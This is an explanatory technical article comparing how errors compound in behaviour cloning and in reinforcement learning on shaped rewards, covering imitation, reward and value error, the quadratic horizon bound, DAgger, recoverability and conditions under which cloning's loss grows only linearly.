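# Error accumulation in behaviour cloning and in reinforcement learning on shaped rewards

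## What are the two training methods, and which errors are compared?

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a policy, the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, picks its next action. Behaviour cloning fits the policy to recordings of an expert, so that it picks the action the expert picked in each recorded situation. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s, learned to steer a van this way from human driving. Reinforcement learning, which doesn't need an expert, adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over a whole run of actions. Engineers often add extra reward along the way to speed up learning, and the result is called a shaped reward.

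Under both methods, errors can accumulate as the task gets longer, but at different stages. A cloned policy can accumulate errors when it acts, because a small mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited. In reinforcement learning, errors in the rewards and in the estimates of future reward can already add up during training, in the numbers the policy learns from.

### The decision process

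The usual mathematical setting for both methods is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s, a)$. A state might be the joint angles and velocities of a robot arm, or the pixels of a video game. At step $t$ the agent observes state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and arrives in $s_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in an episode. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state.

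The return is the total reward from some step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1-t} r_{H-1}$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Santana (2025), *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to only 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, every reward counts in full, which causes no difficulty as long as the episode ends.

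A value function predicts the return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-function is the same thing with the first action fixed in advance:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$ gives $V^\pi(s)$. In an episode of fixed length, both also depend on how many steps remain, so it is simplest to include that number in the state. $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from the start of the episode.

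### A corridor with H squares

In a toy example, an agent starts in a corridor of $H$ squares, numbered 0 to $H-1$, with the goal just past the last one. Every square has a red door and a blue door. The correct door leads to the next square, and the other leads to a side room. The correct colour varies from square to square but is the same in every episode. Going through a correct door earns a reward of 1, any other step earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 1. An expert who knows the correct doors walks straight to the goal and earns a return of $H$.

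The side rooms come in two versions. Either the door locks behind the agent for the rest of the episode, or the agent can take one step back to the square it left. Suppose $H = 100$ and the agent is in square 40 at step 40. If the expert's policy governs all later steps, the Q-value of the correct door is 60, one point for each remaining square. The Q-value of the wrong door is 0 if the room locks and 58 if it does not, since the detour takes two steps.

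Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, ran experiments on the combination lock, a task similar to this corridor. It has $H$ states in a fixed order and two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the first, so the agent has to memorise all $H$ correct actions to reach the goal. It loses a point at every step until it gets there.

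### The two objectives

Cloning looks for policy parameters $\theta$ that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\text{Cloning:}\quad \min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\text{expert}}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning on a shaped reward looks for parameters that make the sum of altered rewards as large as possible:

$$\text{Shaped reward:}\quad \max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad \tilde r = r + F$$

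Here $r$ is the task's own reward and $F$ is the extra term. The logarithmic loss suits a finite set of actions. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, Santana uses the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. In practice, the expectation in the cloning objective is computed as an average over the recorded pairs.

Much of what follows depends on the subscripts on the two expectations, which show the states each method averages over. Cloning uses states that the expert reached, while reinforcement learning uses states that the policy itself reaches, so changing the policy also changes which states are averaged over.

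The extra term $F$ can come from many sources, including a human teacher. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys systems in which a teacher gives reward by pressing a button or speaking, and the program adds it to the task's reward. Some of these systems reduce the weight on the teacher's reward as training goes on. The reason for adding $F$ is easiest to see in tasks that reward the agent only at the goal. In a corridor of 20 squares with locking rooms, an agent that picks doors at random reaches the goal about once in a million episodes, and until then it has no reward to learn from.

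The two methods also work from different information. A cloning program for the corridor gets a list of pairs, such as "square 0, red" and "square 1, blue". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that cloning needs neither the reward function nor the rules by which states change. However, the list doesn't show what lies behind a wrong door or which mistakes are serious. A reinforcement learner gets states, actions, next states and shaped rewards, either from its own attempts or from a log of another agent's. It can find out what a side room is like if those attempts or the log lead into one. It isn't given the correct door, and it optimises only the total shaped reward, even if that differs from what the designer intended.

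### "One-step" and "multi-step"

People use "one-step" to mean different things. Behaviour cloning is one-step in the sense that its loss scores one action at a time. The loss term for square 40 depends on the door the expert took there, and not on anything that happened afterwards. The trained policy still has to act for all $H$ steps.

Reinforcement learning is multi-step because it maximises the sum of rewards over an episode. It would be one-step in the same sense as cloning only if the discount factor $\gamma$ were 0, so that each action was evaluated by its immediate reward alone. Najar and Chetouani describe several systems that treat a teacher's approval this way, which they call myopic discounting.

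One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning is something else again. TD learning is a family of techniques for multi-step reinforcement learning. It fits an estimate $\hat Q$ of the Q-function to a target that is itself partly an estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known member of the family, the one-step target is

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

that is, one observed reward plus the current estimate at the next state. An $n$-step backup waits longer before it relies on the estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) gives its target as $n$ discounted rewards plus $\gamma^n \hat Q(s_n, a_n)$, counting from the state whose value is in question.

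In the corridor, suppose that $H$ is 100 and red is the correct door in square 40. The cloning target there is "red". The one-step TD target for the red door is 1 plus the estimate for square 41, which should be 59. If that estimate is 55, the target is 56 instead of 60, even though the observed reward is accurate. A 10-step backup along the expert's path uses 10 observed points plus the estimate for square 50. Both TD targets are used to train a policy that has to do well over 100 steps, so one-step TD learning is multi-step reinforcement learning despite its name.

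Reinforcement learning does not require TD learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs whole episodes and uses the observed returns, so its target contains no value estimates.

### Three errors

**Imitation error** ($\varepsilon$) is the chance per step that the cloned policy departs from the expert, on states the expert visits. For an expert who always takes the same action $\pi_E(s)$ in a given state,

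$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s\,\sim\,\text{expert}}\big[\,1 - \pi_\theta(\pi_E(s) \mid s)\,\big]$$

This use of $\varepsilon$ is close to that in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), where it stands for the probability of guessing the expert's action wrongly. The cloning loss puts an upper bound on $\varepsilon$, so an average logarithmic loss of 0.01 on the expert's states means that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01. Some error usually remains because the number of demonstrations is finite or the network is too small to reproduce everything the expert does.

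A cloned policy with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 will take a wrong door about once in every hundred squares. Neither the data nor the definition of $\varepsilon$ covers the side room, so we can't predict what the policy will do there. This mismatch between training and test inputs is called covariate shift. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) describes the training inputs as "expert states" and the test inputs as "learner states". Ross and Bagnell (2010) objected in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the standard treatment of imitation as supervised learning assumes training and test data come from one distribution, which is false here. Early mistakes can therefore make later ones more likely (compounding error), and the total cost can grow with the square of the horizon. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success,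 which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will meet.

**Reward error** ($\delta$) is the largest per-step difference between the reward used in training and the reward intended:

$$\delta = \max_{s,a} \big|\tilde r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big|$$

where $r$ is now the intended reward, assumed equal to the task's own. Say the designer of the corridor adds 0.1 on every step on which a camera judges that the agent is facing the goal. The agent can collect this bonus while standing in a locked side room, and $\delta$ is 0.1. Being a maximum, $\delta$ takes in state-action pairs that hardly ever occur, whereas $\varepsilon$ is an average over the expert's states. It also measures size and not harm, since some shaping terms are large and still leave the best policy as it was. The assumption that the task reward is the intended one may itself be generous. *Virtual-Taobao* (2018),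 on a simulator of online shoppers, warns that a hand-designed reward may not be the real one and that a tiny change in it can produce a totally different policy.

**Value error** is the gap between a learned Q-function and the true one, $\hat Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, for the same policy and the same reward. It is separate from reward error. In the camera-bonus corridor, a program could learn the Q-function with no value error and still have a reward error of up to 0.1 per step.

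Value error is also easy to confuse with the quantity that TD training makes small. That quantity is the Bellman residual, the mismatch between neighbouring estimates:

$$e_t = \hat Q(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma \hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) stress in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that the TD loss can be small even when the values at the start of a long episode are badly wrong. A program can compute the TD residual from its own data, but computing the value error requires the true Q-function. Both Xu and colleagues and Park and colleagues therefore used the combination lock, where they knew the true Q-function exactly.

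| Error | Where it enters | States that count |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation error ($\varepsilon$) | Deployment, when the policy acts on its own | Those the expert visits |
| Reward error ($\delta$) | Training target, through the reward at each step | All of them, with every action; the worst pair sets the figure |
| Value error | Training target, through the estimate at a later state | Any state-action pair, though TD training checks only the residual, on pairs in its data |

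The three errors have different units. Imitation error is a probability, reward error is measured in reward per step, and value error is measured in return. We therefore can't tell which method is better by comparing an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 with a $\delta$ of 0.01. To compare the methods fairly, we use the return lost under the intended reward, $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the trained policy. In the corridor, this is the average number of correct doors, out of $H$, that the trained policy fails to go through.

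### The claim under test

The claim is that behaviour cloning accumulates less bias than reinforcement learning on a shaped reward, because its training targets are recorded actions rather than estimates. Bias here means error in the training targets that does not average out with more data.

In the closest published argument, Park and colleagues argue that the TD target is biased at every step of training and that these biases accumulate over the horizon. In next-token prediction, where a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a recorded text, such biases are absent or at least do not accumulate. Next-token prediction has the same form as cloning, so the argument also applies to cloning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* likewise attributes the accumulation of bias in TD learning to inaccurate value estimates in the target.

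This seems right as a statement about targets. The record that the expert took the red door in square 40 is equally good whether the corridor has 50 squares or 5,000, while a TD estimate for square 0 depends on the estimates for the squares after it. But the argument covers only TD learning, which is one kind of reinforcement learning. In a companion post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park grants that policy-gradient methods have much less of this bias, though their variance is higher. They would still inherit the reward error, since they maximise the same shaped sum. A recorded action also shows only what the expert did, which may itself be a mistake. Santana notes that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and a clone will learn to do the same.

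The larger difficulty is that a policy trained on clean targets can still behave badly over $H$ steps. *Virtual-Taobao* draws the opposite conclusion to Park and colleagues from cloning's one-step character, calling compounding error "a problem for methods that fit single-step decisions". The two do not contradict each other, because Park and colleagues are discussing errors in the training target, not what happens once the policy acts on its own. They also tested cloning on four long simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded transitions for each. The cloned policies did not solve all four either, and they failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes, as did the three reinforcement-learning methods that Park and colleagues first tried beside them.

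## How do a cloned policy's errors grow over a long task?

In *ALVINN*, the paper that introduced the driving network, Pomerleau already saw that a cloned driver needs to know how to recover from a mistake. The first version of the network learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, so many of the labels were corrections. The trained network drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted to train it on a person's driving next, but warned that it would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road, not just examples of accurate driving.

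A good driver provides few such examples, because the van stays in the middle and the camera never records the view from the edge. In the follow-up paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau created the missing views with a program that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. The program then changed the driver's steering direction to suit each new position. After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

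This worked because simple geometry gives the right steering direction for a view that the driver never had. Most tasks have no such formula.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much return a clone can lose if it never learns to recover. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until its first mistake, the clone does exactly what the expert would do, so it only reaches states that the expert visits, where the imitation error $\varepsilon$ applies. After that mistake, we assume the clone loses a full point on every remaining step, which is the worst case.

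Say the chance of a mistake on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$ at every step. The chance that the clone has made at least one mistake by the $t$-th step is then at most $t\varepsilon$, and so is its expected loss on that step. Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} t\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

But $\varepsilon$ is an average over the episode, and the mistakes may come mostly at the start. If the error at the $t$-th step is $\varepsilon_t$, these errors add up to $H\varepsilon$, so the chance of having made a mistake by any given step is at most $H\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the loss is then at most

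$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; H \cdot H\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon H^2$$

A longer task has more steps on which the first mistake can happen, which gives one factor of $H$, and more steps that the mistake can spoil, which gives the other.

We can calculate the loss exactly in the corridor with locking rooms. The agent makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and misses the $H-t+1$ points that were left to collect. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* makes the same calculation for a learner that gets completely lost after one error. The table gives the results for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, both for this corridor and for one in which the wrong door also leads to the next square and the agent misses only one point.

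| Expected loss with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $H = 100$ | $H = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong door locks the agent in | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| A wrong door costs one step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The bound, $\varepsilon H^2$ | 10 | 40 |

With locking rooms, doubling the length of the corridor nearly quadruples the loss. Without them, the loss only doubles, because the clone never leaves the states the expert visits and each mistake adds the same loss wherever it happens.

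The loss can't keep growing quadratically, because the clone has only $H$ points to lose. In a corridor of 10,000 squares with locking rooms, the bound would be 100,000 points, but the actual loss would be about 9,000. Growth is close to quadratic only when $\varepsilon H$ is well below 1, which means most episodes contain no mistakes.

For tasks without a fixed end, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the horizon $H$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, give cloning's loss as roughly $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. All of this assumes that the clone can match the expert's action exactly. With continuous actions such as steering angles it can't, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon.

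### A three-state example

The corridor's loss was only about half of the bound, but Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the loss reaches the bound. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-state example of this kind, called LOOP.

An episode of LOOP starts in state $s_0$, where one action leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$. The goal is to spend time in $s_1$, so the expert goes there immediately and stays. An agent in $s_2$ can move to $s_1$ in one step or stay in $s_2$. The expert never enters $s_2$, so the demonstrations contain no example of what to do there.

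Suppose a clone always acts correctly in $s_1$, picks the wrong action in $s_0$ with probability $H\varepsilon$, and stays in $s_2$ if it gets there. Each demonstration has $H$ steps and only one of them is in $s_0$, so the clone's average error on the expert's states is $H\varepsilon / H = \varepsilon$. If $H$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the clone picks the wrong action in $s_0$ in one episode out of ten, and in those episodes all 100 of its actions are wrong. At one point per wrong action, the expected loss is 10, which equals $\varepsilon H^2$.

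Quadratic growth had also been found in sequence prediction. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item but at test time has only its own previous prediction. By the formula it quotes, an error rate of 0.001 in training leads to about 4.7 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 items and 17.7 in a sequence of 200.

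*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out, however, that a clone would lose nothing on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. In LOOP, one demonstration passes through both $s_0$ and $s_1$, and a clone that copies the expert in those two states never reaches $s_2$. So the example shows how much a policy with a given $\varepsilon$ can lose, but not whether cloning would produce such a policy. That depends on how many states the demonstrations miss and on the loss function, since the logarithmic loss allows better guarantees if some available policy matches the expert exactly.

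### DAgger

When a clone reaches states the expert never showed it, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do there. Ross and Bagnell first did this with a separate policy for each step of the task. The first policy learns from the expert's opening actions. The program then runs it for one step and hands control to the expert, whose next action trains the second policy, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of state it will later face, including those that earlier mistakes lead to. This is impractical for long tasks, because a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies.

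Ross and colleagues got the same benefit from a single policy with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording. So far this is ordinary cloning.
2. The trained policy performs the task by itself, while the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there. The program stores these labels but doesn't carry them out.
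4. The program adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the corridor with open side rooms, the first policy might take the wrong door in square 40. The expert labels the side room "step back", and the next policy trains on that label along with all the correct doors. Early policies can make so many mistakes that they reach states a better policy never would, so the program may let the expert take some of the actions in the first few rounds. But Ross and colleagues found that the simple version often works best.

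The guarantee for DAgger concerns a different error rate from $\varepsilon$. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the chance per step that a policy departs from the expert on the states the policy itself reaches. In each round, DAgger picks the policy that best fits all the states collected so far, a strategy known in online learning as "follow the leader". For suitable loss functions, the average error over many rounds comes close to the error of the best single policy on the same collection of states. At least one trained policy must do as well as the average, so its $\varepsilon_\pi$ is close to the lowest the policy class allows. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

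The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) says that formal results exist only for simpler predictors, such as linear ones, but that DAgger works remarkably well with more complex ones too.

His main example is a racing game in which a linear predictor steers a car from images of the screen. The cloned policy failed three or four times per lap, while DAgger soon came close to zero failures with the same number of expert labels. The clone kept falling off the track several times per lap however many demonstrations it was trained on. Its error on held-out demonstrations was also close to its training error, so overfitting was not the cause. This is good evidence that the clone's training data lacked the right states, and that the problem was not simply too little data.

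DAgger can't correct every kind of failure. Bagnell also describes a small drone that learned to fly between trees almost as well as a human pilot. Many of its remaining crashes happened when it dodged a tree and then, after that tree had left the camera's view, flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. A policy that receives only the current image can't take the first tree into account, whatever labels it trains on.

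### Recoverability

How much a low $\varepsilon_\pi$ helps depends on how costly a single mistake is. Recoverability, $\mu$, is the most return that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards:

$$V^{\pi_E}(s) - Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) \;\le\; \mu \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

A small $\mu$ means that the expert can quickly make up for any mistake. Ross and colleagues use this to derive a better bound by handing the episode over to the learner one step at a time. Compare an episode in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest with one in which the learner acts for $t+1$ steps. The two differ in a single decision, which the learner makes in a state it reached by itself. The second episode can therefore be worse by at most $\mu$ times the chance of a mistake in that decision. It takes $H$ such changes to get from an episode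 played entirely by the expert to one played entirely by the learner, so

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \mu H \varepsilon_\pi$$

The bound now has $\mu$ in place of one factor of $H$. In the corridor with open side rooms, a policy that takes a wrong door loses two steps, so $\mu$ is 2. A policy with an $\varepsilon_\pi$ of 0.001 therefore loses at most 0.2 points out of 100, or 0.4 out of 200.

The same bound holds for a cloned policy, but cloning does nothing to keep $\varepsilon_\pi$ low. In LOOP, the expert can always get to $s_1$ in one step, and $\mu$ is 1. But the clone hasn't learned to get back to $s_1$, and in one episode out of ten it makes nothing but mistakes. Its $\varepsilon_\pi$ is therefore 0.1, a hundred times its $\varepsilon$, and the bound is $1 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 10$, the same as before. DAgger would have the expert label $s_2$ as soon as one of its policies went there.

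With locking rooms, an agent that takes a wrong door in the first square loses all $H$ points, so $\mu$ equals $H$ and the bound is $\varepsilon_\pi H^2$ again. Asking the expert what to do in a locked room doesn't help, because nothing the agent does there matters. Swamy and colleagues prove that in problems like this, a policy can keep its loss proportional to the horizon only if its error rate falls as the horizon grows. To lose just 0.1 points in a locking corridor of 100 squares, a clone could make only about 2 mistakes per 100,000 decisions, and to lose 0.2 points in a corridor of 200 squares, only about 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm that queries the expert can avoid the factor of $H^2$.

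Some descriptions of DAgger leave this condition out. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) write in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that interactive methods keep the error proportional to $H\varepsilon$ even in the worst case. They count disagreements with the expert, not lost reward. By this measure $\mu$ is always 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. But going through a wrong door that locks would count as one mistake, even if the agent lost 99 more points as a result.

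Many real tasks probably lie between these extremes. Bagnell suggests reading the horizon in these bounds as the time over which one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the task. A car that drifts towards the edge of a lane can return to the middle within seconds, however long the journey, but a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the mistake.

### The three regimes of covariate shift

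Engineers would rather not keep an expert on call, and cloning often works without one. Spencer and colleagues explain that whether it should work depends on whether the policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from, contains the expert's policy, and whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach. They measure the second condition with $C$, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite.

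| Regime | Policy class contains the expert | Expert visits the learner's states | Most that cloning can lose | What the task demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Close to nothing, given enough data | More demonstrations and a flexible policy class |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | $C\mu H\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon H^2$, whichever is smaller | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | $\varepsilon H^2$ | An expert who answers queries |

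In the easy regime, more data can reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero, and a clone that makes no mistakes stays in the states the expert visits. Outside this regime, some error remains however much data there is, perhaps because the policy lacks some of the information the expert has.

In the Goldilocks regime, so called because it is neither too easy nor too hard, the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert. Its error on its own states is therefore at most $C$ times its error on the expert's, so $\varepsilon_\pi \le C\varepsilon$. Substituting this into the recoverability bound gives the figure in the table. This bound improves on $\varepsilon H^2$ only if $C\mu$ is smaller than $H$. In the open corridor with 100 squares, $C$ would have to be below 50. If the expert never takes a wrong door, $C$ is infinite, but an expert who occasionally takes one and steps back gives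 the learner examples of how to recover.

Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE for this regime. One version runs the learner in a simulator to see which states it visits, then gives more weight to the expert's examples from those states. If the learner is near the edge of the road ten times as often as the expert, each demonstration from there counts ten times in training. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the algorithm has to repeat the procedure. With accurate weights, the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, and the expert doesn't have to label anything new. The analysis assumes unlimited data, but in a small data set a heavily weighted state may appear only a few times.

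A self-driving car can have this problem when its input includes its own previous action. Human drivers who are braking usually continue to brake, so repeating the previous action matches the demonstrations very well. If the cloned car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to covariate shift here also, arguing that the clone can see all the relevant variables and would learn the right rule with enough varied data and a policy class that contains the expert. Other researchers had thought the clone was mistaking an effect of the expert's decisions for their cause.

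They also found that the usual simulated benchmarks for imitation learning belong to the easy regime and that plain cloning solves them. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle compounding errors. They think many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

### The cost of keeping an expert available

In the hard regime, someone has to label the states the learner visits, which is awkward for a person. A driver labelling for DAgger has to give a steering angle at every moment while the car follows different commands, and gets no feedback from the wheel. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings.

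Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, calculate when the labels are worth their price. Their version of DAgger asks for only one label per round, on a state picked at random from the learner's latest run. Suppose that one such label costs as much as $k$ state-action pairs from an ordinary demonstration. Let $B$ be the number of policies in the class, which includes the expert's, and let $R$ be the largest possible return. Leaving out minor terms, the guarantees for a budget that buys $N$ labels are

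$$\text{Labels on request:}\ \ \frac{\mu H \ln B}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{Cloning:}\ \ \frac{R H \ln B}{kN}$$

The labels give the better guarantee if $k$ is well below $R/\mu$. In the open corridor with 100 squares, $R$ is 100 and $\mu$ is 2, so a label could cost up to about 50 times as much as a demonstrated step before the labels lose this advantage. With locking rooms, $R/\mu$ is 1, so the labels never give the better guarantee for the same cost.

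They also tested the method on four simulated robot-movement tasks of 1,000 steps each. With half as many labels as cloning had, it matched or beat cloning on several tasks, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. The expert in these tests was a trained neural network that could answer any number of queries, so the effort of labelling was hypothetical. A second version starts from recorded demonstrations and asks for labels only afterwards, so the expert doesn't have to label an untrained policy's mistakes.

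The expert doesn't have to be human. Kakade and Sun describe an off-road racing car whose expert was a planning program that, during training, had expensive sensors and enough computing power to replan constantly. The learner had to drive with cheap on-board sensors, such as a camera, and could query the planner as often as needed. A program can serve as the expert when it can already do the task under better conditions than the learner will have.

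Recoveries can also be collected without any queries, as Pomerleau did with shifted images. *Imitation Learning*, a set of course slides from the University of Washington, covers two newer techniques. One adds noise to the expert's controls during the demonstration, so that the expert has to keep correcting and the recording includes the corrections. It fails if the expert can't do the task with noisy controls. The other fits a model of how actions change the state and uses it to find actions that lead back to states in the demonstrations, but the model is reliable only close to the recorded data.

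## When does cloning avoid quadratic growth?

The bound $\varepsilon H^2$ does not specify how small the imitation error becomes after training on $N$ demonstrations, or which mistakes remain. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses both together and proves that, under certain conditions, the loss from ordinary cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. This holds even if no mistake can be undone and the expert never labels the states the clone visits.

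### Two worst cases that don't coincide

Let $\Pi$ be the policy class and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in it (the $B$ in Li and Zhang's guarantees). Each of the $N$ demonstrations is a complete episode, and $R$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode. If the agent can earn a point at every step, as in the corridor, $R$ equals $H$ and the rewards are called dense. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, $R$ is 1 however long the task takes.

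The older argument has two steps. First, a policy that fits $N$ demonstrations has an imitation error $\varepsilon$ of order $\ln|\Pi|/N$. The demonstrations contain $NH$ actions, but actions from the same episode are not independent evidence, so the error need not be $H$ times smaller. If it snows on one trip in a thousand, a driver's first 500 trips probably contain no snow, however long each trip is. Second, the clone makes a mistake somewhere in an episode with a probability of up to $H\varepsilon$, and it can then lose all $R$ points. Together, these steps give a loss of order $RH\ln|\Pi|/N$, or $H^2\ln|\Pi|/N$ with dense rewards.

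Each step of the argument is tight for some kind of mistake, but the kinds differ. The error $\varepsilon$ can stay as high as $\ln|\Pi|/N$ when mistakes cluster, as when the clone gets every step wrong on snowy trips and none wrong on other trips. But then only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes contain a mistake. That fraction rises to $H\varepsilon$ when no episode contains more than one mistake, and a few demonstrations are enough to expose such mistakes. In LOOP, for example, every demonstration shows the right action in $s_0$.

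### Counting whole episodes

Foster and colleagues replace the error per step with an error per episode. Let one policy act while the other names the action it would have taken in each state, and let $\rho$ be the probability that they disagree at least once. If they never disagree, the clone earns what the expert earns. Otherwise it loses at most $R$, so

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; R\,\rho$$

The value of $\rho$ is the same whichever of the two policies acts. They pass through the same states as long as they agree, so an episode without any disagreement is equally likely under either policy. We can therefore measure $\rho$ on the expert's episodes and apply it to the clone's, and covariate shift adds no further factor of $H$.

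It remains to show that cloning makes $\rho$ small. The logarithmic loss, added up over an episode, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone takes the whole recorded sequence of actions. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's episodes, even though the loss scores one action at a time. A standard result for maximum likelihood then says that, with probability at least $1-p$,

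$$D^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/p)}{N}, \qquad D^2 = \sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P_{\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi_E}(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

Here $P_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces episode $\tau$. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two policies produce each episode with the same probability and 2 if they have no episode in common. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound because the data consist of $N$ independent episodes, whatever their length.

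For a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is at most $4D^2$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\ln(|\Pi|/p)}{N}$$

which has one factor of $H$ fewer than the older bound.

Training that minimises the number of mistakes, rather than the logarithmic loss, gets the same guarantee if the policy makes no mistakes on the demonstrations. The two methods differ when training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. If the clone's logarithmic loss per episode is 0.01 above the minimum, the additional lost reward is of order $0.01R$, but if its rate of mistakes per step is 0.01 above the minimum, the additional lost reward can be of order $0.01RH$.

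### The bounds and their conditions

The result depends on whether the policy uses the same rule at every step. If it has a separate rule for each step, chosen from a set $\Pi_1$, there are $|\Pi_1|^H$ possible policies, so $\ln|\Pi| = H\ln|\Pi_1|$. This restores the missing factor of $H$.

| Order of the loss, deterministic expert | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
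| Total reward at most $R$ | $R\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ | $HR\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / N$ |
| Dense rewards ($R=H$) | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ | $H^2\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / N$ |

Suppose every square of the locking corridor shows one of ten symbols, redrawn each episode, and the symbol determines the correct door. If the same rule applies to every square, there are $2^{10}$ possible rules. With 10,000 demonstrations, $H\ln|\Pi|/N$ is then 0.07 points for 100 squares and 0.14 for 200. If the program learns a separate rule for each square, the figures are 6.9 and 27.7. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that the factor of $H^2$ is unavoidable in a worst case where policies have separate rules.

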